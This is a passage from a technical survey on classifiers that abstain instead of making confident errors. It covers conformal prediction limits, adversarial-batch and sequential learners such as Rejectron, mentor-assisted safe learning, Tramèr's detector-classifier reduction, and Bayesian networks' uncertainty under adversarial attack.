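The proof assumes only that the new patient comes from the same population as the others. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It is therefore among the 95 smallest with probability at least 95%, in which case the interval contains the true outcome. If the model is poor, the errors are large and the interval is wide, but the guarantee still holds.

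Statisticians call this probability "coverage", which is different from the share of inputs that a selective classifier answers. The probability is an average over patients. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's intervals could therefore be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right more than 95% of the time for everyone else. If 4% of patients are under 25, intervals that are wrong for all of them and right for 99% of the others are still right for 95% of patients overall.

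The patient would prefer a guarantee for people with exactly the same age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that rules this out if the guarantee must hold for every distribution. Any method with such a guarantee has intervals of infinite average length at almost every input, except those with a positive probability of recurring exactly.

The reason is similar to the one for the circle, where a line could cut off any unseen point. For any input $x$ and any outcome $y$, however implausible, we can change the distribution so that the outcome is $y$ for all inputs in a neighbourhood of $x$ too small for the training sample to be likely to reach. The training data will probably be the same as before, so the method will produce the same interval at $x$. But under the changed distribution, the interval has to contain $y$ with probability 95%. Since this is true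 for every number $y$, the interval has to be infinitely long on average.

The theorem is about numerical outcomes, but the argument also applies to class labels. With ten labels, a method that guarantees 95% coverage at each input has to include each label with a probability of about 95%, so its sets contain on average at least about 9.5 of the ten labels, which amounts to abstaining. The no-confident-error property is stricter, because it requires every answer to be right, not just 95% of them at each input. Without assumptions about how labels vary from one input to the next, a method that meets even the weaker requirement gives almost no information about new inputs.

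Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement of 95% reliability on average within every possible group of patients that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A method can achieve this by aiming for 99.5% reliability overall, because even if all the failures fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. The researchers prove that essentially no method does better than this. For groups as small as 1% of the population, the overall target rises to 99.95%, which makes the intervals wider.

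Later work makes progress by adding assumptions or weakening the guarantee. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method by Zhang and Candès that achieves an approximate guarantee for individual inputs if the scores used to build the prediction sets follow a mixture distribution. Barber and colleagues note that per-input guarantees are also possible in the limit of infinite data if the outcomes vary smoothly with the inputs.

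They also show that, for groups restricted in advance, for instance to patients within some distance of one another, their method gives useful intervals once the sample is large compared with the complexity of the collection of groups. For images with 3,072 colour values and groups that make up at least 1% of the population, the condition in their theorem requires about 100 million held-out examples, if its unspecified constant is one. Even then, the guarantee is an average over each group, so a group of similar images can still contain an image on which the model is confidently wrong.

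## Guarantees and limits when an adversary picks the inputs

An average guarantee offers little protection when an adversary chooses the inputs. A classifier with a tiny error rate is still wrong on some inputs, and an adversary who finds one can submit it repeatedly. Repeated errors can also occur without an adversary. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 that starts to receive scans of patients with COVID-19. Each new scan may look normal by itself, but if the system misclassifies one, it will probably misclassify the rest.

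A learner that must always answer cannot guarantee a low error rate on arbitrary inputs, even if the true rule belongs to a simple class that the learner knows. In the extreme case where every training input is the same point, the learner can do little better than guess on other inputs.

Letting the learner abstain is not enough by itself. The version space strategy never errs, but for some simple classes, such as intervals, it may abstain on every new input. A learner that answers more often must sometimes answer where hypotheses that fit the data disagree. If such an answer is wrong, the adversary can repeat that input to cause more errors. Goldwasser and colleagues get around this by letting the learner see the unlabeled test inputs before it decides which ones to answer, so it can detect a suspicious cluster of similar inputs.

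### Learning from unlabelled test inputs

Their learner first trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled inputs from a distribution $P$. Nature then draws $n$ test inputs from $P$, and an adversary replaces as many of them as it likes with inputs of its own. The adversary knows the training data, the classifier, the true rule $f$ and the learner's code. It cannot change $f$, which belongs to a known class $C$ with two labels. The learner receives the resulting batch and runs an algorithm called Rejectron:

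1. Search $C$ for a rival classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training input and disagrees with $h$ on as many test inputs as possible, ignoring test inputs already rejected.
2. If the rival disagrees with $h$ on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise stop, and answer with $h$ on all inputs where $h$ agrees with every rival found so far.

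The search needs only an ordinary training procedure that finds the classifier in $C$ with the fewest errors. The learner runs this procedure on an artificial data set containing $n+1$ copies of each training input, with the label $h$ gives it, and one copy of each remaining test input, with the opposite label from $h$. Each round of rejection removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

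Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rule labels some interval positive and everything else negative. The training inputs are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, all negative, and $h$ labels everything negative. The positive interval could lie in any of the ten gaps. The batch contains 60 ordinary inputs, six in each gap, and 40 that the adversary placed inside the true interval, which runs from 0.41 to 0.48.

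With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first search finds an interval that covers all 46 test inputs between 0.4 and 0.5. It contains no training input, so it agrees with $h$ on the training data, but it disagrees with $h$ on 46% of the batch. The learner rejects those 46 inputs. The next rival can cover only the six inputs in another gap, which is below the 10% limit, so the learner stops and correctly answers "negative" on the remaining 54. If the true interval had been in a different gap, the learner would have made at most six errors. Always answering "negative" would have made at least 40 errors, and the version space strategy would have abstained on the whole batch.

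The learner answers at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch wrongly, whatever the adversary puts in it. This is because the true rule $f$ agrees with $h$ on every training input and disagrees with it exactly where $h$ is wrong. If $h$'s errors on the inputs still to be answered made up more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, $f$ would qualify as a rival and the search would continue.

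Rejectron rarely rejects ordinary inputs. Every rival agrees with $h$ on the training inputs, so Rejectron never rejects one of those. Ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution, and a few classifiers from $C$ define the rejected region. A region this simple is unlikely to contain many ordinary test inputs if it contains no training inputs.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of the batch that the learner answers wrongly and the share of the original test inputs that it rejects are both at most

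$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of $C$. For intervals, $d = 2$. With 95% confidence, 10,000 training inputs and a batch of 10,000 give a limit of 7.6%, and a million of each give 0.92%, which still permits about 9,200 confident errors in the batch. The limit on rejections applies to the inputs that nature drew. If the adversary replaces most of the batch, the learner may have to reject most of it.

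A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the errors but raises the bound on rejections in proportion. To rule out all errors in the batch, $\varepsilon$ has to be below $1/n$. Rejectron then rejects every test input on which at least one classifier that fits the training data disagrees with $h$. This is the version space strategy again, and the bound on rejections exceeds 100%.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, every algorithm has an error rate and a rejection rate that add up to at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. When test inputs come from $P$, the error rate of ordinary learning falls much faster, roughly as $d/n$. Guarantees are weaker still if no classifier in $C$ is perfect. If the best one is wrong on a fraction $\eta$ of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that the error rate and the rejection rate both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5%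 when $\eta$ is 2%.

### What a deployed network usually lacks

The learner needs the whole batch before it gives its first answer, which rules out uses such as a driverless car, which cannot collect ten thousand scenes before reacting to the first. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that delayed rejection can still be useful, for example in a filter for illegal images that classifies each upload immediately and runs Rejectron every night to flag suspicious ones for inspection.

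The class $C$ must also be simple compared with the amount of data. A network that can fit its training set under any labelling has a VC dimension of at least $n$, which makes $\varepsilon^*$ greater than one and the bound uninformative. Even when the bound is informative, it limits only the number of errors in a batch. An adversary who needs a single confident error can place one bad input among 10,000, and the learner can answer it wrongly without violating the theorem.

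The theorem does protect against repetition, and a small experiment on handwritten letters illustrates this. For each of eight letters, the adversary found one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 near-copies, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 of its 256 levels. SelectiveNet, a neural network with a built-in option to reject, misclassified all the adversarial images. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that any method that fixes its rejection rule before seeing the test inputs has this weakness. They then trained a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, and rejected whatever clearly belonged to the test set. This method, a simplified relative of Rejectron, had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters.

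### Inputs that arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a batch. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner receives either a random input from a distribution $P$ or an input inserted by an adversary, without being told which. It answers or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was random. The adversary may insert any number of inputs.

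For thresholds on a line, the version space strategy abstains on at most about $2\log T$ random inputs on average, or 28 in a million rounds. The adversary can keep choosing inputs between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive, but the learner is not penalized for abstaining on those. A learner that had to answer them could make a number of mistakes proportional to $T$.

For intervals, the learner can instead answer "negative" between two neighbouring inputs already known to be negative, answer "positive" between two known positives, and abstain elsewhere. It errs at most once, when the first positive input falls between two known negatives, because that positive then separates the negatives on its left from those on its right. With this one possible error allowed, the number of abstentions on random inputs grows only logarithmically with $T$.

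Goel and colleagues extend the idea to every class of finite VC dimension, provided the learner knows $P$. A class shatters a set of $k$ inputs if its hypotheses produce all $2^k$ labellings of them, and the VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set it shatters. Let $\rho_k$ be the probability that the current version space shatters $k$ fresh random inputs. The learner starts with $k = d$. For each new input, it computes what $\rho_k$ would become under a positive label and under a negative one. If both values are at least 60% of the current $\rho_k$, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value.

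A wrong prediction means the true label was the one with the smaller value, so every error cuts $\rho_k$ by at least 40%. When $\rho_k$ falls to $T^{-k}$, the learner reduces $k$ by one and continues. It can reduce $k$ only a limited number of times, which limits the number of errors.

Random inputs seldom lead to abstention. If each label preserves at least 60% of $\rho_k$, the two portions must overlap, because they add up to more than 100%. The version space then shatters some sets of $k$ inputs whichever label the new input has, so it also shatters those sets with the new input added. But the learner moves down to level $k$ only when sets of $k+1$ random inputs are very rarely shattered.

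The expected number of errors is at most about $d^2\log T$, and the expected number of abstentions on random inputs is at most $6d$. For intervals, with logarithms to base 2, that means about 80 errors and 12 abstentions in a million rounds, however many inputs the adversary inserts. The adversary still has considerable influence over when the errors happen. The learner also depends on receiving the correct label after it answers, since otherwise it would not notice its mistakes. Many deployed systems get no such feedback. (It can do without labels after abstentions.)

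The problem is much harder when the learner does not know $P$. It cannot simply estimate $P$ from past inputs, because the adversary may have inserted any of them. For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues give an algorithm whose errors and abstentions on random inputs are both of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, which is several thousand in a million rounds. They prove a similar bound for axis-aligned rectangles and leave other classes open.

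All of these bounds assume correct labels. Heinzler's master's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), allows each label to be wrong with a fixed probability $\eta$ below one half, but only for thresholds and a known $P$. One label can no longer eliminate a hypothesis, so the learner collects a group of labels from the middle of the region where its hypotheses disagree and discards the hypotheses that fit them badly. The thesis also repairs some of the earlier proofs.

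Heinzler's learner makes at most one error on average, and its number of abstentions on random inputs grows slowly with the number of rounds $T$, as $\log^2 T$. However, the constants are large. With 10% of labels wrong and a million rounds, the bound allows about 28,000 abstentions, a thousand times as many as the bound without noise.

### Calibration against an adversary

Calibration is possible even against an adversary that chooses the labels as well as the inputs. *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* (Kuleshov and Ermon, 2017) gives a method that works with any existing system that gives probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome. The method divides the system's forecasts into narrow bands and runs a separate calibration algorithm in each, which uses past outcomes to adjust new forecasts. In the long run, the frequency of each outcome matches the adjusted forecasts to within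 a chosen tolerance. For a broad family of accuracy measures, the adjusted forecasts are also nearly as accurate on average as the originals.

In one experiment, the adversary always chose the label that the forecast made less likely. The adjusted forecasts quickly became calibrated but were not very accurate. Calibration gives some protection here, because a system that is wrong whenever it is confident cannot keep making confident forecasts and stay calibrated.

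An adversary that causes errors less often can avoid this restriction. Suppose a diagnostic system tells 100,000 patients in turn that they are healthy, with confidence 0.99, and is right about the first 99,000 and wrong about the last 1,000. After the first 99,000 patients, the observed frequency of right answers is 100%, slightly above the stated 99%. Each confident error then improves the system's calibration by bringing the frequency closer to 99%, which it reaches exactly after the last patient. A long enough run of forecasts could include any fixed number of confident errors and still be calibrated.

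### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

When mistakes are irreversible, knowing how much harm each one can do may matter more than counting them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that in each round either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the chance that the agent gets through all $T$ rounds safely. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor.

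Plaut and colleagues want the agent's overall chance of staying safe to approach the mentor's as $T$ grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls to zero. Standard online learning requires only that the average loss per round goes to zero, so 1,000 crashes in a million trips could be acceptable progress.

The agent has to infer from past advice what would be safe now. Write $\pi(x)$ for the mentor's action on input $x$, and $\mu_t(x, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in round $t$. The main assumption, called local generalisation, is that for some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

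$$|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

If $L$ is 0.1 and the agent copies what the mentor did on an input 0.001 away, it adds at most 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe. The agent can therefore follow an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and ask for help when an input is far from those it has asked about. It may still choose the wrong action, but the harm is limited.

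Local generalisation is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is learnable in the standard online setting. Some classes are learnable whatever inputs the adversary chooses. Others, including thresholds, are learnable only if the input is drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, which the adversary chooses.

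Classification often violates local generalisation. Suppose a right label has payoff 1 and a wrong label has payoff 0. Two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close, yet copying the label from one to the other changes the payoff by 1. Local generalisation then holds only if inputs with different labels are at least $1/L$ apart. If an agent knew the size of this gap, it could avoid all errors by answering only when an input is closer than that to one whose label it knows.

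In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to agents whose actions affect what they encounter next. In their example, one of two untried actions leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. An agent that can learn only by trying them cannot know which to choose, but a mentor can tell it. Under similar assumptions, they prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and that the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero.

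This result covers environments with infinitely many states, but learning can be very slow. In a state space with $m$ dimensions, the bound on total lost reward over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(2m+1)/(2m+2)}$. Reducing the bound on average lost reward per round tenfold therefore takes $10^{2m+2}$ times as many rounds. That factor is 10,000 in one dimension and $10^{22}$ in ten.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* lists two further limits: the agent must measure the similarity between situations perfectly, and a mentor must be available. A 2026 result by Liaw and Plaut replaces the mentor with a safe fallback action that gives zero reward. The agent can measure how unfamiliar each situation is, and gradually learns how far it can trust its trained policy. The result assumes that situations arrive at random from a fixed distribution and that rewards change gradually across situations,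 so an error in a slightly unfamiliar situation cannot do too much harm. It limits the total loss from errors, as the theorems with a mentor do, but does not guarantee that the agent abstains before every error.

### Why detecting attacks is about as hard as resisting them

None of these learners has the no-confident-error property on a ball around an ordinary image. Tramèr proves that, if computing time does not matter, a model that may reject altered images can be robust at most twice as far from the original image as one that must classify them correctly.

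Suppose a detector (a classifier that may reject its input) labels an image $x$ correctly and makes no confident error within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. We can use it to build a classifier that never rejects. If the detector accepts an image $\hat{x}$, the new classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image. If the search finds nothing, it guesses.

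This classifier is right on every $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is close enough to $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The detector accepts $x'$ and never gives a wrong label within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the label of $x'$ is correct. For the same reason, a code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct about half as many.

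The classifier is too slow to use. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the search covers up to nine levels for each of 3,072 colour values, or up to about $10^{2931}$ images. Nobody knows how to search such a set reliably when the detector is a deep network.

Conversely, given a classifier that is right everywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, we can build a detector that rejects $\hat{x}$ if any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. Suppose the detector accepts some $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The image halfway between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, so the classifier gives both the same label. This image is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier is right about it. The label of $\hat{x}$ is therefore correct as well. This detector is also slow in general.

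A classifier that resisted attacks much better than existing ones would be remarkable even if it were slow. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training, the standard defence, fits a network to attacked versions of its training images. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, it can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images but does much worse on new ones. The construction needs no extra data, so a strong claim about a detector implies an equally strong claim about a classifier trained on the same data.

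Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. Twelve of them made claims that implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. The following table shows the claims for four detectors on CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon$ as the largest change to any colour value:

| $\epsilon$ | Detector's claimed accuracy under attack at $\epsilon$ | Best classifier's accuracy under attack at $\epsilon/2$ |
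|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

The detector in the second row is one of the two whose claimed results were plausible by this test. The other was for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and its claimed result was at least 30%, where the best classifier reached 55%. One detector for handwritten digits was claimed to withstand changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An adversary allowed to make changes that large can often turn one digit into another, so no detector could do what was claimed.

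The comparison does not prove that the twelve claims are false, since the detectors' designers could have made a breakthrough without noticing, but Tramèr considers inadequate testing a more likely explanation. Most of the designers had tested against fixed attacks instead of ones designed to defeat their detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

Mathematically proven claims fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier on CIFAR-10 was provably right on 39% of images for changes up to 4/255. A certified detector that was efficient enough to run reached 37% for changes up to 8/255.

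For the no-confident-error property, the theorem sets a limit on coverage. Suppose a model has the property on the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around every ordinary image, with coverage $c$. For each of the images it answers, the construction gives a classifier that is right throughout the ball of radius $\epsilon/2$. Therefore

$$c \le A(\epsilon/2),$$

where $A(r)$ is the largest share of images that any classifier, however slow, can label correctly throughout a ball of radius $r$. A model with 90% coverage and no confident errors within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy under attack at 4/255, when the best known, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. With 30% coverage, it would imply nothing surprising.

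The theorem does not rule the property out, even at high coverage. Human vision is presumably robust to such small changes, so $A$ may be close to one, and a future network could come close to it. Tramèr leaves open whether a fast detector always yields a fast classifier, and whether more computation at inference time could make classifiers more robust without more data. The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for stickers and other patches placed on an image does not obey it. The proof also does not cover inputs far from any ordinary image, where a network may be confidently wrong even without an attack.

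## The argument from ideal Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network takes a weighted vote where the version space strategy demands unanimity. The designer chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the network's weights $w$. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to give a posterior:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w).$$

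Each setting of the weights is a different network, and networks that fit the data well gain probability. To classify an input $x$, the model averages the predictions of all the networks, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, explain why this average might be uncertain in the right places. The networks agree on the training inputs because they all fit them, but away from those inputs each network's answer is largely arbitrary. Averaging many conflicting answers gives something close to an even split, even if each network is confident. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) still describes this as the expected behaviour, with epistemic uncertainty near zero inside the training set and high outside it. If this held for every input, the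 average could be confidently wrong only near the training data.

### Entropy and disagreement

Two networks with equal weight are enough to show how this works. The table gives the probability that each network assigns to the first of two labels, and the resulting uncertainty in natural logarithms:

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Mean entropy of the two | Mutual information |
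|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| Ambiguous digit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Strange image | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average prediction. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the mean entropy of the individual networks:

$$I(w; y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = H\big[p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\,H\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big].$$

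Mutual information measures how much we would learn about which network is right by seeing the label of $x$. Both networks give the same even odds for the ambiguous digit, so we would learn nothing about them from its label. They make conflicting predictions for the strange image, so its label would be evidence for one of them. Mutual information is therefore the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, while predictive entropy also includes aleatoric uncertainty.

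Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, showed the difference by turning one handwritten digit into another in two ways. When they blended the pixels, the halfway point was an unnatural overlay of the two digits, and both entropy and mutual information rose there. When they used a second network to generate a sequence of realistic but ambiguous digits, entropy rose again, but mutual information stayed roughly constant because the classifier had seen similar images in training.

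Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so a model that abstains when entropy is high will abstain wherever the networks disagree strongly. But if the networks agree on a wrong label, both scores are as low as they are for the clear digit in the table. The argument for Bayesian networks therefore depends on the networks disagreeing wherever their average is wrong.

### Three approximations

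Nobody can compute the average over all networks exactly, so researchers estimate it from samples. The most accurate method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle and simulates its motion over the surface that the posterior defines. The position after many small steps is one sample. If the simulation runs long enough, the samples follow the true posterior.

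Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran this method on CIFAR-10 using 512 specialised processors. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass through the whole training set. Generating all 870 samples took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They offered the method as a tool for studying Bayesian networks and did not recommend it for practical use.

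Dropout takes much less computation. It randomly switches off some of a network's units, and engineers normally use it only in training. If they leave it on afterwards and run the same input, say, 20 times, they get 20 different predictions, which they can treat as coming from 20 networks. Smith and Gal note that this approximation tends to describe the posterior around a single solution and to understate the uncertainty.

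A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of their predictions, and the spread among those predictions serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

### Gal and Smith's theorem

Gal and Smith prove that an idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples. They use a broad definition that covers two cases: an input far from the training data that gets a confident label, and a small change that turns one confident label into a different one. There are two labels, 0 and 1, and the network's average output $p(x)$ is the probability of label 1. A prediction is confident if $p(x)$ is above $1-\epsilon$ or below $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ might be 0.1. The theorem has five premises:

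1. No training input has both labels.
2. The network is invariant to every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged, such as shifting an object within a picture. The training set then effectively includes all transformed versions of its inputs.
3. Every network in the posterior fits this enlarged training set exactly, with output 1 or 0 as the label requires.
4. The average output $p(x)$ changes continuously with $x$.
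5. Outside certain balls around the training inputs, the mutual information is at least $H(\epsilon)$, the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is 0.325.

The proof begins by constructing the balls. Because the fit is exact, the average output at a training input with label 1 is 1. By continuity, the average output stays above $1-\epsilon$ throughout some ball around that input. Likewise, each training input with label 0 has a ball in which the average output stays below $\epsilon$. Inside each ball, the network therefore gives the label of the training input at the centre.

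Outside the balls, predictive entropy is at least as large as mutual information, so

$$H(p(x)) \ge I(w; y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \ge H(\epsilon).$$

The entropy of a two-label prediction is highest at 0.5 and falls symmetrically on both sides. The inequality therefore implies $\epsilon \le p(x) \le 1-\epsilon$, which means the prediction is not confident. A model that abstains when entropy reaches $H(\epsilon)$ answers only inside the balls. (Gal and Smith require the mutual information to be strictly above $H(\epsilon)$, but continuity makes that impossible at the edge of a ball, and "at least" is enough for the proof.)

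The second premise is meant to provide coverage. Gal and Smith's example is a data set of two concentric spheres, one for each label. A network that is invariant to rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify both spheres correctly. Without that invariance, an ideal Bayesian network would be confident near its training points and abstain on the rest of the spheres.

### How much the premises assume

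The fifth premise contains most of the conclusion. It requires high uncertainty far from the training data, and the theorem concludes that confidence is low there. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they do not prove an ideal network exists. They also acknowledge that some Bayesian networks will violate the premise because their uncertainty rises too slowly or not at all. To support the premise, they cite a type of network with one hidden layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. They leave it to experiments to show whether realistic networks come close to the ideal.

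To catch adversarial examples, the uncertainty has to rise very quickly with distance from the training data. Yet a new photograph of a cat usually differs from every training photograph by far more than the few colour steps an attacker needs. An ideal network would have to be confident about the new cat and uncertain about a slightly altered copy of a training photograph. It would have to distinguish the two through its invariances, because distance in pixels cannot.

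Taken literally, the premise about invariance is also very strong. Label-preserving transformations can turn a training picture of a cat into any other picture of a cat, so a network that fits every transformed picture exactly would be right about every picture of a cat by assumption. Gal and Smith mean only invariances that designers can build in, such as rotation, and they concede that the right set is very difficult to define for real data.

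The argument also has a gap inside the balls, where the network's prediction is right only if the true label doesn't change. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the network has no built-in invariances. The training input 0 is negative and the training input 1 is positive. Each network in the posterior classifies inputs above some threshold as positive, and the posterior spreads the thresholds evenly between 0 and 1. A share $x$ of the networks then classifies input $x$ as positive, so the average output is $x$.

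This model satisfies the premises. It fits both training inputs, and its average output is continuous. Each network is certain of its own answer, so the mutual information equals the predictive entropy. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the balls have radius 0.1, and the model abstains on inputs between 0.1 and 0.9. If the true threshold is 0.95, the model answers "positive" with more than 90% confidence on every input between 0.9 and 0.95, and it is wrong on all of them. These confident errors are not adversarial under Gal and Smith's definition, because the prediction never changes within the ball.

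The model's confidence is still correct on average over the possible truths. If the true threshold is uniformly distributed over the interval, the answer "positive" at 0.92 is right with probability 92%. But excluding every confident error would require $\epsilon$ to be zero, which brings back the version space strategy.

### Digits with a known density

Gal and Smith tested the theory on artificial digits whose probability they could compute. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network, to compress each handwritten digit into two numbers and to turn any two numbers back into an image. They placed a small bell curve on the position of every 0, 1 and 4 in this two-dimensional space and added the curves together to get a known density. They then generated a training set of 5,000 images from this density.

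The mutual information from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was high where the density was low, as the theory predicts. Gal and Smith then attacked the Bayesian network and an ordinary one with a method that had won a 2017 competition. The table shows how often the attack changed the label, and how often random noise of the same size did:

| Largest change to a pixel | Monte Carlo network: attack | Monte Carlo network: noise | Ordinary network: attack | Ordinary network: noise |
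|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

The attack damaged the Monte Carlo network only slightly more than noise did. At the larger size, the average entropy on attacked images was 0.59 for the Monte Carlo network and 0.03 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary network was usually wrong and very confident.

These results favour the Bayesian network but do not show that it made no confident errors. Gal and Smith report average entropy, so the network could still have been confident in a few of the changed labels. The attack tried to change the label but did not try to keep the uncertainty low. Each step also used a single new sample from the posterior, which gives a noisy estimate of the average prediction. The data did not meet the first premise either, since some of the artificial digits were ambiguous.

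### Holes in dropout uncertainty

Dropout did worse than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In both papers, the two researchers mapped MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in two dimensions, generated an image for each point on the map, and measured the network's uncertainty about it. The dropout network's uncertainty was reasonable near the training data. Farther away, it had "holes" that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not have, where the images were nonsense but the predictions were very confident. Smith and Gal show one such image that the dropout network confidently classified as a 2.

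An attacker can find the holes just by checking the network's confidence at each point on the map. Gal and Smith tried this by choosing confident points as far as possible from the training data. The network was more than 90% confident on 76% of the resulting images, compared with 60% for a standard attack that follows the network's gradients, though they generated only 15 images.

Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes, because different networks have holes in different places. It also made attacks somewhat harder. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, a strong attack changed 37% of the labels from one dropout network and 26% from an ensemble of four. With changes of up to 0.175, the figures were 91% and 79%.

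### Later attacks on Bayesian networks

Smith and Gal also tested dropout on photographs of cats and dogs. Mutual information separated attacked images from clean and noisy ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Predictive entropy reached only 0.07 on the same task, so the network's average prediction was almost always more certain on attacked images than on the others.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code and found that even the modest success of mutual information came from mistakes. The code left a normalisation layer in training mode, so the result for one image depended on the others in its batch. It also clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1 when they should have ranged from 0 to 255. This made the noisy control images nearly identical, and the network was wrongly certain about them. The attack also applied the softmax function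 twice, which weakened it. After they corrected these errors, the uncertainty score detected attacks no better than chance.

They found similar errors in other work that reported robust Bayesian networks. In one case, researchers had reported 97% accuracy under attack for a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but accuracy was 2% under a corrected attack.

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. To test detection, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected the most uncertain first. They averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5, random rejection 50, and the worst possible detector 12.5. For this test, the attack changed the label, then spent another 40 steps lowering the uncertainty.

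| Data and method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 60 |
| MNIST, dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 27 |
| MNIST, ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | – |
| FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 92.3% | 6.7% | 41 |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 93.0% | 5.4% | 29 |
| FashionMNIST, ordinary network | 92.3% | 8.0% | – |

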